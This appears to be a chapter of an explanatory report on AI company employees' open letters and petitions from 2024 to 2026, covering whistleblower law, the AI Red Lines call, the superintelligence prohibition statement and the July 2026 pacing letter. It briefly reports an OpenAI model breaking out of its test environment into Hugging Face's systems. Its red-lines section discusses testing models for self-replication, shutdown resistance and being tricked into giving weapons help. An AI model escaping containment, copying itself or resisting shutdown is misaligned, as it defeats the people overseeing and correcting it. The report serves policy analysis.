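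European law gives more protection to people who go public. The EU directive protects them if they have already reported a breach to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe the breach poses an imminent danger to the public interest. This is close to the fourth demand in the Right to Warn letter. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it would not protect someone who disclosed a frightening but legal experiment.

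These protections could make a future limit on AI development easier to enforce, since employees would be among the first to know about a secret training run. If Congress made such runs illegal, California's existing general whistleblower law would protect any employee in the state who reported one to the government. An international agreement would have the same effect only if it became part of domestic law.

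Private-sector AI staff have no equivalent federal protection. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would add federal protection, with a standard much easier to meet than California's threshold of 50 casualties.

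Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. His office counted 22 groups supporting it, but Legisletter's tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, shows no action since the bill was referred to committee. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*), but the House and Senate still had to agree on a final text.

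The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft, includes its own whistleblower protections. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so its effect on Californian employees would depend on whether SB 53's protections survived. In October 2026, three House members introduced a broader bill to protect whistleblowers at any company under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and any of these bills not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

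None of these laws or proposals would clearly protect people who sign a policy petition. Whistleblowers report a particular danger or breach to an authority, while petition signers usually reveal nothing confidential and tell the public that the rules should change. SB 53 would therefore give little help to an employee fired for signing the July 2026 statement. A much older part of California's Labor Code, which bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, would probably be a better basis for a lawsuit, though it would not protect Google DeepMind's staff in London.

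## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025

In 2024, staff of frontier AI companies took their complaints to their employers and to the state of California. In September 2025, a few dozen employees joined Nobel laureates and former presidents in the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a request to the world's governments. The journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September, at the meeting marking the 80th anniversary of the United Nations.

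Three organisations ran the campaign: The Future Society, a Berkeley research centre called the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and CeSIA, a French nonprofit that works to prevent major AI risks. Their launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), listed more than 200 people and 70 organisations as supporters, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers. The list has since grown to more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations.

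### What the signers asked for

The signers urge governments "to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI" by the end of 2026, and to ensure the lines are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They do not say which lines, or whether the agreement must be a treaty. A companion article on the OECD's AI policy site, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, describes the proposal as an "international political agreement", which need not have legal force. The launch release, however, warns of what will happen without "binding international rules".

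The FAQ on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* website gives a more modest timetable than the text of the call. The organisers hoped that by the end of 2026 either the UN General Assembly would begin work on a resolution welcoming the red lines and inviting negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a joint ministerial statement launching negotiations for a binding treaty. This timetable is more realistic than the text, since treaties usually take years, but people signed the text. Neither step would put any red line into operation, so governments could meet the organisers' milestone and still fall well short of what the call requests.

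The organisers suggest a treaty that sets common rules, which each country would enforce through its own laws, with licences for advanced systems, compulsory safety audits and severe penalties. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could independently check compliance. OpenAI's leaders had proposed an agency on the same model in May 2023.

### Limits on uses and limits on behaviours

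The organisers give examples of red lines but endorse none of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to work out the definitions. They sort the examples into limits on use and limits on behaviour. Limits on use bar people from using an AI system for certain purposes, even if it is capable of them. Limits on behaviour restrict what the system itself does, even when a user tells it to, so they apply mainly to developers.

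The lines below are a selection from the organisers' examples. The last column follows from what each line forbids.

| Example line | Kind | What an inspector would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No handing nuclear launch decisions to AI | Use | Who gives the order, and whether that person can really refuse |
| No social scoring or mass surveillance | Use | What police and other agencies do with the systems they buy |
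| No replication or major self-improvement without human authorisation | Behaviour | Whether the model copies or modifies itself when it gets the chance |
| No help with weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Whether anyone can get such help out of the model, including by trickery |
| No system that people cannot shut down after losing control of it | Behaviour | Whether shutdown works even if the model resists |

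Limits on use and limits on behaviour can both address the same harm, such as impersonation. The first would forbid a fraudster from using a model to imitate somebody's voice, while the second would require the developer to build a model that never passes itself off as human, whoever asks.

An inspector can learn very little from testing a model about whether a country obeys a limit on use. With nuclear weapons, the inspector would have to understand the chain of command, which is among the things a state is least willing to show foreigners. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but each largely has to take the other's word for it. Limits on surveillance are somewhat easier to check, because surveillance leaves behind contracts, cameras and victims.

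Inspectors can test for a forbidden behaviour before a model's release if somebody has defined it precisely. Self-replication is a fairly good candidate. A tester can put the model in a sealed computer network, give it tools and a reason to escape, and see whether it copies itself to another machine. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define. The companion article raises the question of whether a persuasive answer counts, or a request for more computing power to finish a harmless job. It suggests defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system substantially more capable of achieving goals in future, but that might also cover an AI agent that installs useful software. The article proposes agreeing first on which cases are clearly forbidden and which are clearly acceptable, then using case studies to narrow the grey area between them.

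Even with a good definition, it is difficult to prove that a model will never do something. If a regulator wants 95 percent confidence that a model gives dangerous weapons advice less than once in a million requests, the tester needs about three million trials without a failure, because a model that fails exactly once in a million would still pass that many trials about 5 percent of the time. This also assumes that the trials resemble real requests, but attackers search for requests that work.

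In the earlier *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), including several leading scientists, had already said that developers should demonstrate convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous testing or mathematical proofs. The companion article agrees, but says of the developers of current language models that "probably they cannot" do so. Nobody understands the inner workings of these models well enough, and the models learn largely by imitating human beings, who do many of the things that the lines would forbid.

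The article compares this with nuclear power, where an operator has to prove that an accident is extremely unlikely before switching on the reactor. Applied strictly to AI, this standard would keep today's language models off the market, a far more drastic result than most people would expect from a list of forbidden behaviours.

The wording of a red line can also make it much weaker than it sounds. The example about self-replication and self-improvement covers only what AI does "without explicit human authorization". By 2026 frontier companies were deliberately using AI to help build its successors. A company that authorised each step could argue that it had not crossed the line.

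### The signers from AI companies

The launch release names three people from frontier companies: Wojciech Zaremba, a cofounder of OpenAI; Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer; and Ian Goodfellow, a principal scientist at Google DeepMind. Goodfellow invented generative adversarial networks, a method of training two neural networks against each other, and founded a Google team that studied machine learning security. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is now on the list of signatories, but the release doesn't mention him, so he may have signed later.

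Most of the others are researchers and engineers. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* and the featured names on the website together include 18 current employees of Google DeepMind, 9 of Anthropic and 6 of OpenAI. Many of them work on safety, including Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in the company's alignment methods. Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, who had signed both 2023 texts, also signed this one. Meta's only signer appears to be a software engineer.

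Some coverage gave the impression that xAI and Baidu staff had also signed. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) named both among the companies where signatories "have worked or are currently working", but no current employee of either company is on the list. The link to xAI is Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who also advised the company. The link to Baidu is Ya-Qin Zhang, a former Baidu president who had become a professor at Tsinghua University.

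The Chinese developer Z.ai went further than any American frontier company by signing as an organisation. Its founder, Jie Tang, signed too.

The company employees who signed have said very little about why. The campaign's website carries comments from eight signers, none of whom work for an AI company. OpenAI later quoted Pachocki as writing that the rapid rise of machine intelligence calls for "extreme caution", but he was not explaining his signature.

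A few insiders did more than sign. In its acknowledgements, the Global Call for AI Red Lines thanks Fabien Roger of Anthropic for feedback on the statement, and thanks Roger, Goodfellow and Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind for helping to recruit more signatories. Recruiting others takes more effort than signing and is harder to disown later, so for at least these three there is some evidence of conviction beyond their signatures.

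Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei did not sign, as Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* noted at the launch. All three had signed the extinction statement two years earlier, as had Zaremba and Goodfellow. Elon Musk did not sign the call either. None of the companies seems to have commented publicly on the call or on the employees who signed it.

Jackson points out that the Red Lines signers wanted binding rules, unlike those who signed the extinction statement, and that AI companies generally prefer voluntary commitments. This is consistent with OpenAI's and Google's opposition to SB 1047, but less so with Musk's support for the bill. A chief executive might also hesitate to sign because outsiders would treat the signature as a promise by the whole company, and the text doesn't specify what the company would be promising.

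### Why staff might accept red lines more readily than a ban

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted 15 current employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among those calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The Red Lines list has 33 from the same companies. The comparison is rough because the Red Lines list has had longer to grow, but one would expect it to have more.

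Many red lines forbid things that the companies already say they won't do. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a written framework for managing dangerous capabilities. The organisers quote OpenAI's framework, under which the company would "halt further development" of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

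An employee who supports such a line in public is asking the government to hold the company to its own policy and its competitors to something similar, so a manager would find it awkward to object. But an employee who calls for a ban on superintelligence is asking the government to forbid what several of these companies are trying to build, and can expect harder questions about why they still work there.

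Red lines also leave most AI work unrestricted. Researchers can keep training larger models and improving products, as long as the models stay within the limits. That might not be true under the strict standard of proof, but that standard doesn't appear in the text of the call.

### The objection that signing costs little

If the companies have already promised to respect these limits, their staff give up almost nothing by asking for them. Signing is easier still because the text names no specific line. One signer may have had only nuclear launch in mind, while another may have wanted to stop AI systems from improving themselves. The organisers made the call easy to support on purpose. Before the launch, they compared various policies in a survey and found that red lines had the most support. They describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree.

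They reply that a company's promise is worth much less than an enforced rule. The Global Call for AI Red Lines says red lines should "build upon and enforce" voluntary commitments and hold every advanced developer to shared thresholds. The organisers add that companies define critical capabilities differently, and that governments would have to harmonise and strengthen those definitions. A year later, two of the organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, complained in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that companies still "set, measure, and judge their own limits".

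Decent evidence supports this reply. Jackson cites research suggesting that companies keep such voluntary promises only about 52 percent of the time. Anthropic has loosened its safety policy since the call, which it could do because it set the policy itself.

A company can also lose money by keeping to a line that matches its own policy. In early 2026 the US Department of War wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused. Over a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Many more people signed this letter than the Red Lines call, although Google employs far more people than Google DeepMind alone. The letter named specific limits that a powerful customer was then trying to remove, so its signers knew much more clearly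 what they were asking their employers to give up.

The objection is mostly right about signing the call in September 2025, but mostly wrong about the policy. Enforced red lines could cost the companies a great deal, especially if they had to prove in advance that their models would never cross one. But the employees who signed did not have to say whether they would accept those costs.

### Where the deadline stands

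As of 5 December 2026, less than four weeks before the call's deadline, governments have reached no international agreement that sets and enforces red lines. When the call launched, Transformer predicted that it would do little for concrete governance, mainly because of American opposition. Within days of the launch, Michael Kratsios, Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI.

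The organisers had hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026 and define a fuller set at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva that July. Johnson reports in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that when the dialogue opened, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still describing what any future agreement should look like. The campaign's own progress report mentions six workshops in five countries and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty. The workshops repeatedly identified the same six dangers, including loss of control, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. This is useful groundwork, but the workshops' conclusions do not bind any government.

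Official interest grew in autumn 2026. On 7 September, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 22 September, exactly a year after the launch, the Dutch government published a call by the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By 24 September, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed the call.

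This is the closest governments have come to the organisers' softer milestone. However, CeSIA and The Future Society responded by urging governments to open negotiations on international thresholds "now", which suggests that negotiations had not yet begun. They also asked for a limit on recursive self-improvement until developers could do it safely. That is stricter than their earlier example of a red line, which would have allowed self-improvement with human authorisation.

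In November France hosted talks that led to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) commits its signatories to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Six countries and ten companies signed, and the companies included OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that CeSIA said it lacked teeth. OpenAI and Anthropic were thus willing to join an international declaration as companies, but this one contained no red lines.

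The United States and China have talked about guardrails, and Britain has proposed an international compact for 2027, but neither effort has produced enforceable red lines. The General Assembly could still take up a resolution before the new year. Guterres seems to be planning for a later date. On 24 November he asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). If they take the full year, they will finish almost eleven months after the call's deadline.

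## The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Red Lines call, issued a month earlier, would still have let AI companies build almost anything within agreed limits. TIME counted more than 700 signers at the statement's launch, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's ally Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that more than 120,000 people had signed by early December. Very few of them worked at a frontier AI company.

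### Two conditions and no judge

The signers set two conditions for lifting the prohibition: broad scientific agreement that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". A reluctant public could therefore keep the prohibition in place even after scientists were satisfied. Read strictly, the statement rules out lifting the prohibition before both conditions are met but doesn't require lifting it afterwards.

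Nobody has the job of deciding when either condition is met. A government could ask a national academy or an international panel about the science, but it would first have to choose whose opinion counts. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for companies that want to build superintelligence. Including them would give those companies a say in when the restriction on them ends, but a panel without them would lack a lot of expertise.

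The statement also leaves open how safe superintelligence would have to be. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed, told Cumming that he wants proof that the yearly risk of losing control is below one in a hundred million, as for nuclear reactors. He said companies admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. The lowest of those is ten million times his limit, though the companies' figures may not be yearly. Russell also said that the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. If scientists adopted his standard, the proposal would probably work as a ban for a long time.

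The institute's launch release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, cites a poll in which 64 percent of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, since the 95 percent is everyone who did not choose the 5 percent option, presumably including people with no opinion. The poll also leaves out the rest of the world, which superintelligence would affect too.

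A company can try to increase public buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement after leaving OpenAI, recalled colleagues there saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI", or people would be angry and not let them build it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks.) An advertising campaign could help meet the second condition without making anything safer, which is a good reason to have the first condition as well.

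### Forbidding the companies' own goal

TIME noted that Sam Altman has described OpenAI as a "superintelligence research company". Meta and Google DeepMind are also pursuing superintelligence, according to *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers' call on AI labs* (Nolan, 2025). An OpenAI employee who signed the statement was therefore asking the state to outlaw the work its chief executive says it exists to do. This demand goes further than any in the other texts in this series. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, after which the companies could have continued towards the same goal.

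In the short run, though, the 2023 letter would have been more disruptive, because it applied to the next generation of models regardless of their capabilities. The 2025 statement would not affect ordinary AI development until somebody came close to superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, told TIME that superintelligence could take as little as one to two years, while others expect it much later or doubt that current methods can get there. Someone who thinks it is decades away could sign without expecting to disrupt anybody's work for years.

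In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, Fortune (2026) reported. The pause would go further than the statement. His promise seems to be the closest thing to legislation so far.

### Fifteen employees

Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, was the only current OpenAI employee TIME found among the launch signers. By November, the Future of Life Institute counted four signers at OpenAI, five at Google DeepMind and six at Anthropic, none of them in leadership. It found none at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* does mention researchers from Meta, but they may have been former employees.

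Fifteen of the more than 120,000 signers, or about one in 8,000, came from frontier companies. That ratio is slightly misleading, since anyone could sign and these companies employ a tiny part of the population. Support for SB 1047, the 2024 California bill, is a better comparison. Thirty-four employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the bill while their employers opposed it, whereas nine people from those two companies signed the statement.

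Professors and former company employees were much more prominent among the signers than serving employees. Hinton had left Google, and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio and Russell are academics, as is Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. By the end of October the signers included eight Nobel laureates, more than half the number of serving employees who had signed from the three leading companies.

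The fifteen have said little about why they signed. The launch release includes comments from two actors, a prince and a former president of Ireland, but none from anyone at a frontier company. Gao's reasons became clearer in July 2026, when he wrote about the need to coordinate to slow the race. Kokotajlo, who no longer worked at a frontier company, called the statement "basically common sense" and added that it was not a detailed policy proposal.

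The small number probably reflects both fear and disagreement. Aguirre favours fear as the explanation, telling TIME that "the beliefs are already there" but people do not feel free to state them. One OpenAI employee, however, wrote in an online discussion that they would happily support a pre-emptive ban on *dangerous* superintelligence, but not a ban or pause on AI generally. Their reasons included the benefits people would lose and the computing power that would accumulate during a ban, ready for use as soon as it ended. Someone with those views might reasonably hesitate to sign a text that leaves the line between dangerous superintelligence and AI generally so unclear.

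### The missing chief executives

Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis had signed the extinction statement but did not sign this one. Elon Musk, who had signed the same institute's pause letter, did not sign it either. Signing would have been odd, because each could then have been asked why his company was still working on superintelligence.

Peng Zhang, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Z.ai, did sign, but his signature is hard to interpret. In December the institute's own AI Safety Index placed Z.ai in the weaker group of companies for risk assessment, safety frameworks and sharing information, well behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose chief executives had not signed. A company behind the leaders also has less to lose from a rule that stops everyone before they reach superintelligence. Zhang may well be sincere, but he has not obviously run his company more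 safely than the chief executives who declined.

No frontier company seems to have answered the statement directly. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), posted two weeks later, comes closest, though it does not respond to the statement. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) describes the post as one of the company's starkest warnings yet because it says that superintelligent systems could be catastrophic. OpenAI recommended shared standards among the frontier companies, public oversight in proportion to a system's capabilities, and regular reporting on AI's effects. As in its 2023 proposal for an inspection agency, the company favored supervising the development of superintelligence rather than forbidding it.

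### Objections from around the industry

People close to the industry made most of the public arguments against the statement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) collected the exchange in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Dean Ball, who had recently advised the White House on AI, called the statement counterproductive and silly. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser, endorsed Ball's criticism and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Ball later joined OpenAI and by July 2026 had signed the employees' statement on pacing, so he evidently did not object to every kind of restraint.

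Ball complained that the signers had avoided saying how a prohibition would work, and that any real version "would not feel nice to sign". Tegmark replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour rules are far easier to implement.

The definition of superintelligence determines what a ban would make illegal. The statement's preamble describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch release says "most". A system that beat everyone at research and programming but negotiated badly might be legal under the first definition and illegal under the second. A more serious problem is that nobody can tell from a half-finished training run whether it will produce superintelligence. A workable law would have to draw its line earlier, at something measurable such as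 computing power, and would then also cover some systems that would never have become superintelligent.

Mowshowitz, who signed the statement, reads the prohibition as covering anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. That reading is sensible, but applying it requires someone to estimate the chance.

Ball also disliked the word "until". He said he would have kept quiet about a text that simply opposed ever building superintelligence, but he could not see how existing research would continue under a rule that required proof of safety first. Kokotajlo was surprised, since he took the conditions to be a concession to people like Ball. Such a rule does pose a difficulty, because scientists may need to study systems close to superintelligence before they can agree on how to control it, and a cautious regulator might forbid those systems.

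Enforcement is the harder problem. Ball argued that without worldwide coordination, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible, and that preventing this would require a global body with enormous power, which could be worse. The blogger Scott Alexander defended stating the goal first and working out plans afterwards, and asked why such a body would be worse than doing nothing. Governments already ban unsafe technologies without one, as another reply pointed out, but those bans are easiest to keep where cheating brings little advantage. A country that expected superintelligence to bring it military dominance would have a strong reason to cheat, so inspections would need to be unusually intrusive.

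From an American point of view, China is the obvious country to suspect of cheating. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, replied that neither country "wins" by building something it cannot control. He pointed out that Xi Jinping had personally asked for the agreement with Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command. That example shows that the two governments can agree when both see the danger, but Harris's argument would persuade only a government that believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

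### OpenAI's subpoenas

Aguirre's claim that people were afraid to speak came at a bad time for OpenAI. In August 2025, the company had served a subpoena, a legal demand for documents, on Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that had worked on SB 53, California's AI transparency law. A sheriff's deputy brought another subpoena to Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Calvin waited until the bill was law before telling the story on 10 October.

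OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). That report appeared two days before the statement's launch, so OpenAI was not retaliating for the statement. The campaign group Ekō, whose petition supplied 5,000 of the statement's signatures, also received a subpoena.

The subpoenas came out of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI over its move away from nonprofit control. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the filing raised "legitimate questions" and that the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with OpenAI's competitors. According to The Decoder, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was transparency about who funded the critics. Calvin says Musk has never funded Encode.

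Kwon published the list of requests to show what OpenAI wanted, and thezvi reproduces it in *OpenAI #15*. Several requests concern Musk, and two also cover coordination with the Future of Life Institute or Meta. But the fifth is for the identity of every funder, and the seventh is for all documents and communications about SB 53, whether or not Musk was involved. Kwon said that "all" is standard language, which lawyers on each side then negotiate down, and that OpenAI had not opposed the bill.

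Kwon's explanation covers only some of the requests. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, accepted that the company could seek evidence for its claim that Musk was harassing it, as long as the requests were narrow. He said it was highly unusual to subpoena a nonprofit for filing a brief like Encode's, and that three of the other recipients had not filed one. They had all campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That would have been a decent excuse, but Kwon instead called the subpoena to Encode a routine step.

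The risk to dissenters inside the company was indirect. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with former OpenAI employees, among others. Encode refused to hand anything over. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the demand he received amounted to asking for a list of everyone the group had talked to about the restructuring, including journalists and former staff. An employee thinking of confiding in such a group would now have to consider that OpenAI's lawyers might ask to read the conversation.

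Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected publicly on the day of Calvin's posts. Speaking for himself, he wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was saying so at "possibly a risk to my whole career". He did not want OpenAI to become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He also praised Kokotajlo for resisting the exit agreements in 2024. Achiam recalled how quickly the company had corrected that mistake, but this time Kwon defended the decision.

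Kwon also said that employees were free to express their views on regulation even when they disagreed with the company, and cited OpenAI's assurance in 2024 that staff could sign a petition for SB 1047. Achiam, a senior employee whose job included thinking about the company's mission, evidently still worried about his career despite such assurances. Gao signed the superintelligence statement twelve days after Achiam's post and was still working at OpenAI the following July.

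## Pacing the Frontier, July 2026: more than a thousand employees sign

By November 2025, fifteen current employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July 2026, and 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it by that evening. AI had become much more capable in the meantime, which must explain part of the difference. The July signers also asked for far less, and two of their employers publicly agreed with them.

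Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. OpenAI, which had subpoenaed Encode less than a year before, helped shape the text that Encode was promoting.

### The text, clause by clause

The signers begin with the hope that AI could make the future dramatically better, "but that outcome is not guaranteed". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, disliked this opening. His line-by-line response appears in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's account of the letter (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Soares said experts disagree about whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20 percent or above 90 percent,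 and that engineers with such doubts about a bridge would not start by talking about better commutes. He is right about the tone, but the sentence also had to suit signers like Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who does not think the current pace is dangerous yet.

The main factual claim is that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". The signers are well placed to report what their companies believe, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. They add that it is hard to predict how much automation would speed up progress, but that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities growing faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Even Soares called this part solid.

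The signers then say that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with "emerging risks", improve security and supervise AI better. The sentence is very cautious, since "may need" and "option" each weaken it. "Emerging risks" is ambiguous. Soares suspected that the public would think of AI models hacking companies, while many signers had human extinction in mind. Mowshowitz agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but thought it was the right choice because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things might get.

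The signers then say that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier. Their request would build on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". That work had been rather chaotic. Nolan reports that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Soares read the mention of this work as a pretence that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz saw it as a way to present the request to the White House as a continuation of its own policy. His reading seems more likely, because the request is addressed to the US government.

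The signers ask that government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing. They do not ask for a pause, a treaty or a limit, and they give no date or budget. An administration could comply by funding some research and sending officials to a few meetings. The signers also avoid asking for an international regulator, which Michael Kratsios had ruled out at the UN ten months earlier.

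The request covers "automated AI development", so it targets AI that does AI research, not chatbots or medical software. As with the red line on self-improvement, a company could try to stay outside its scope by having staff approve each step.

### Who signed, and who did not

The list grew from 1,171 names soon after the launch to 1,224 on 29 July and 1,293 on the morning of 30 July. By 2 August it had 1,324, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026).

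The table uses the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* from the first evening. The last column comes from the researcher Andrew Trask, who divided slightly later counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of the list | Rough share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
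| Meta | 62 | 5% | no estimate |
| Others | 18 | 2% | no estimate |

The staff shares are rough estimates. LinkedIn headcounts depend on what people write in their profiles, and Trask counted signers by searching the web page for each company's name, which can count a person twice if the name is also in their job title. The Google figure is the least reliable because he compared signers from all of Google with a headcount of about 10,000, roughly the size of DeepMind alone. DeepMind's real share is therefore probably below 1.9 percent.

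Still, the order is probably right, and Anthropic's staff seem to have signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's. People worried about AI may be more likely to join Anthropic. Signing was also safest there, because the chief executive and several cofounders had signed.

About 96 percent of the staff in Trask's three groups had not signed by that evening. Not signing is weak evidence of what they believe, because some disagreed, some were afraid and many had probably not heard of the statement yet.

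Unusually many senior people signed. Besides Dario Amodei, Anthropic's signers included its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and three more cofounders: Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann. OpenAI's included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI work, signed too. Google's senior signers included Anca Dragan, its vice president for AI safety and alignment, and Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

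Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed within days. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* also lists Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, as a signer. But that article wrongly attributes another signer's comment to Sutskever, so it is not strong evidence on its own that Legg signed.

We can't calculate how senior the signers are overall, because hundreds of them give their title as "Member of Technical Staff", which can mean almost anything. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains Anthropic's base models, is one of them. The list also includes recruiters, salespeople and a content producer, who may be just as worried as the researchers but have less first-hand knowledge of where the research is going. One OpenAI employee is listed only as "Roon", a social media name. Roon had signed with a real name, but the organisers apparently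 preferred the pseudonym.

Many of the signatories had backed earlier texts, including Victoria Krakovna and Zachary Kenton, who had signed both 2023 statements and the Red Lines call. William Saunders, who had backed the 2024 Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI, signed as an Anthropic employee, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September.

Amodei was the only chief executive of a large frontier company to sign, and he argued for pacing at greater length in an essay that September. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk are not on the launch-day list. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's AI company was conspicuously missing.

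Some of the chief executives who did not sign were open to the idea. Altman had discussed pacing tools with the White House and wanted the government to control them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Two weeks before the statement, Hassabis had proposed an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would test frontier models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become binding. Musk and Altman endorsed the proposal. Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher, wrote in her comment that Hassabis had publicly supported the ability to slow down.

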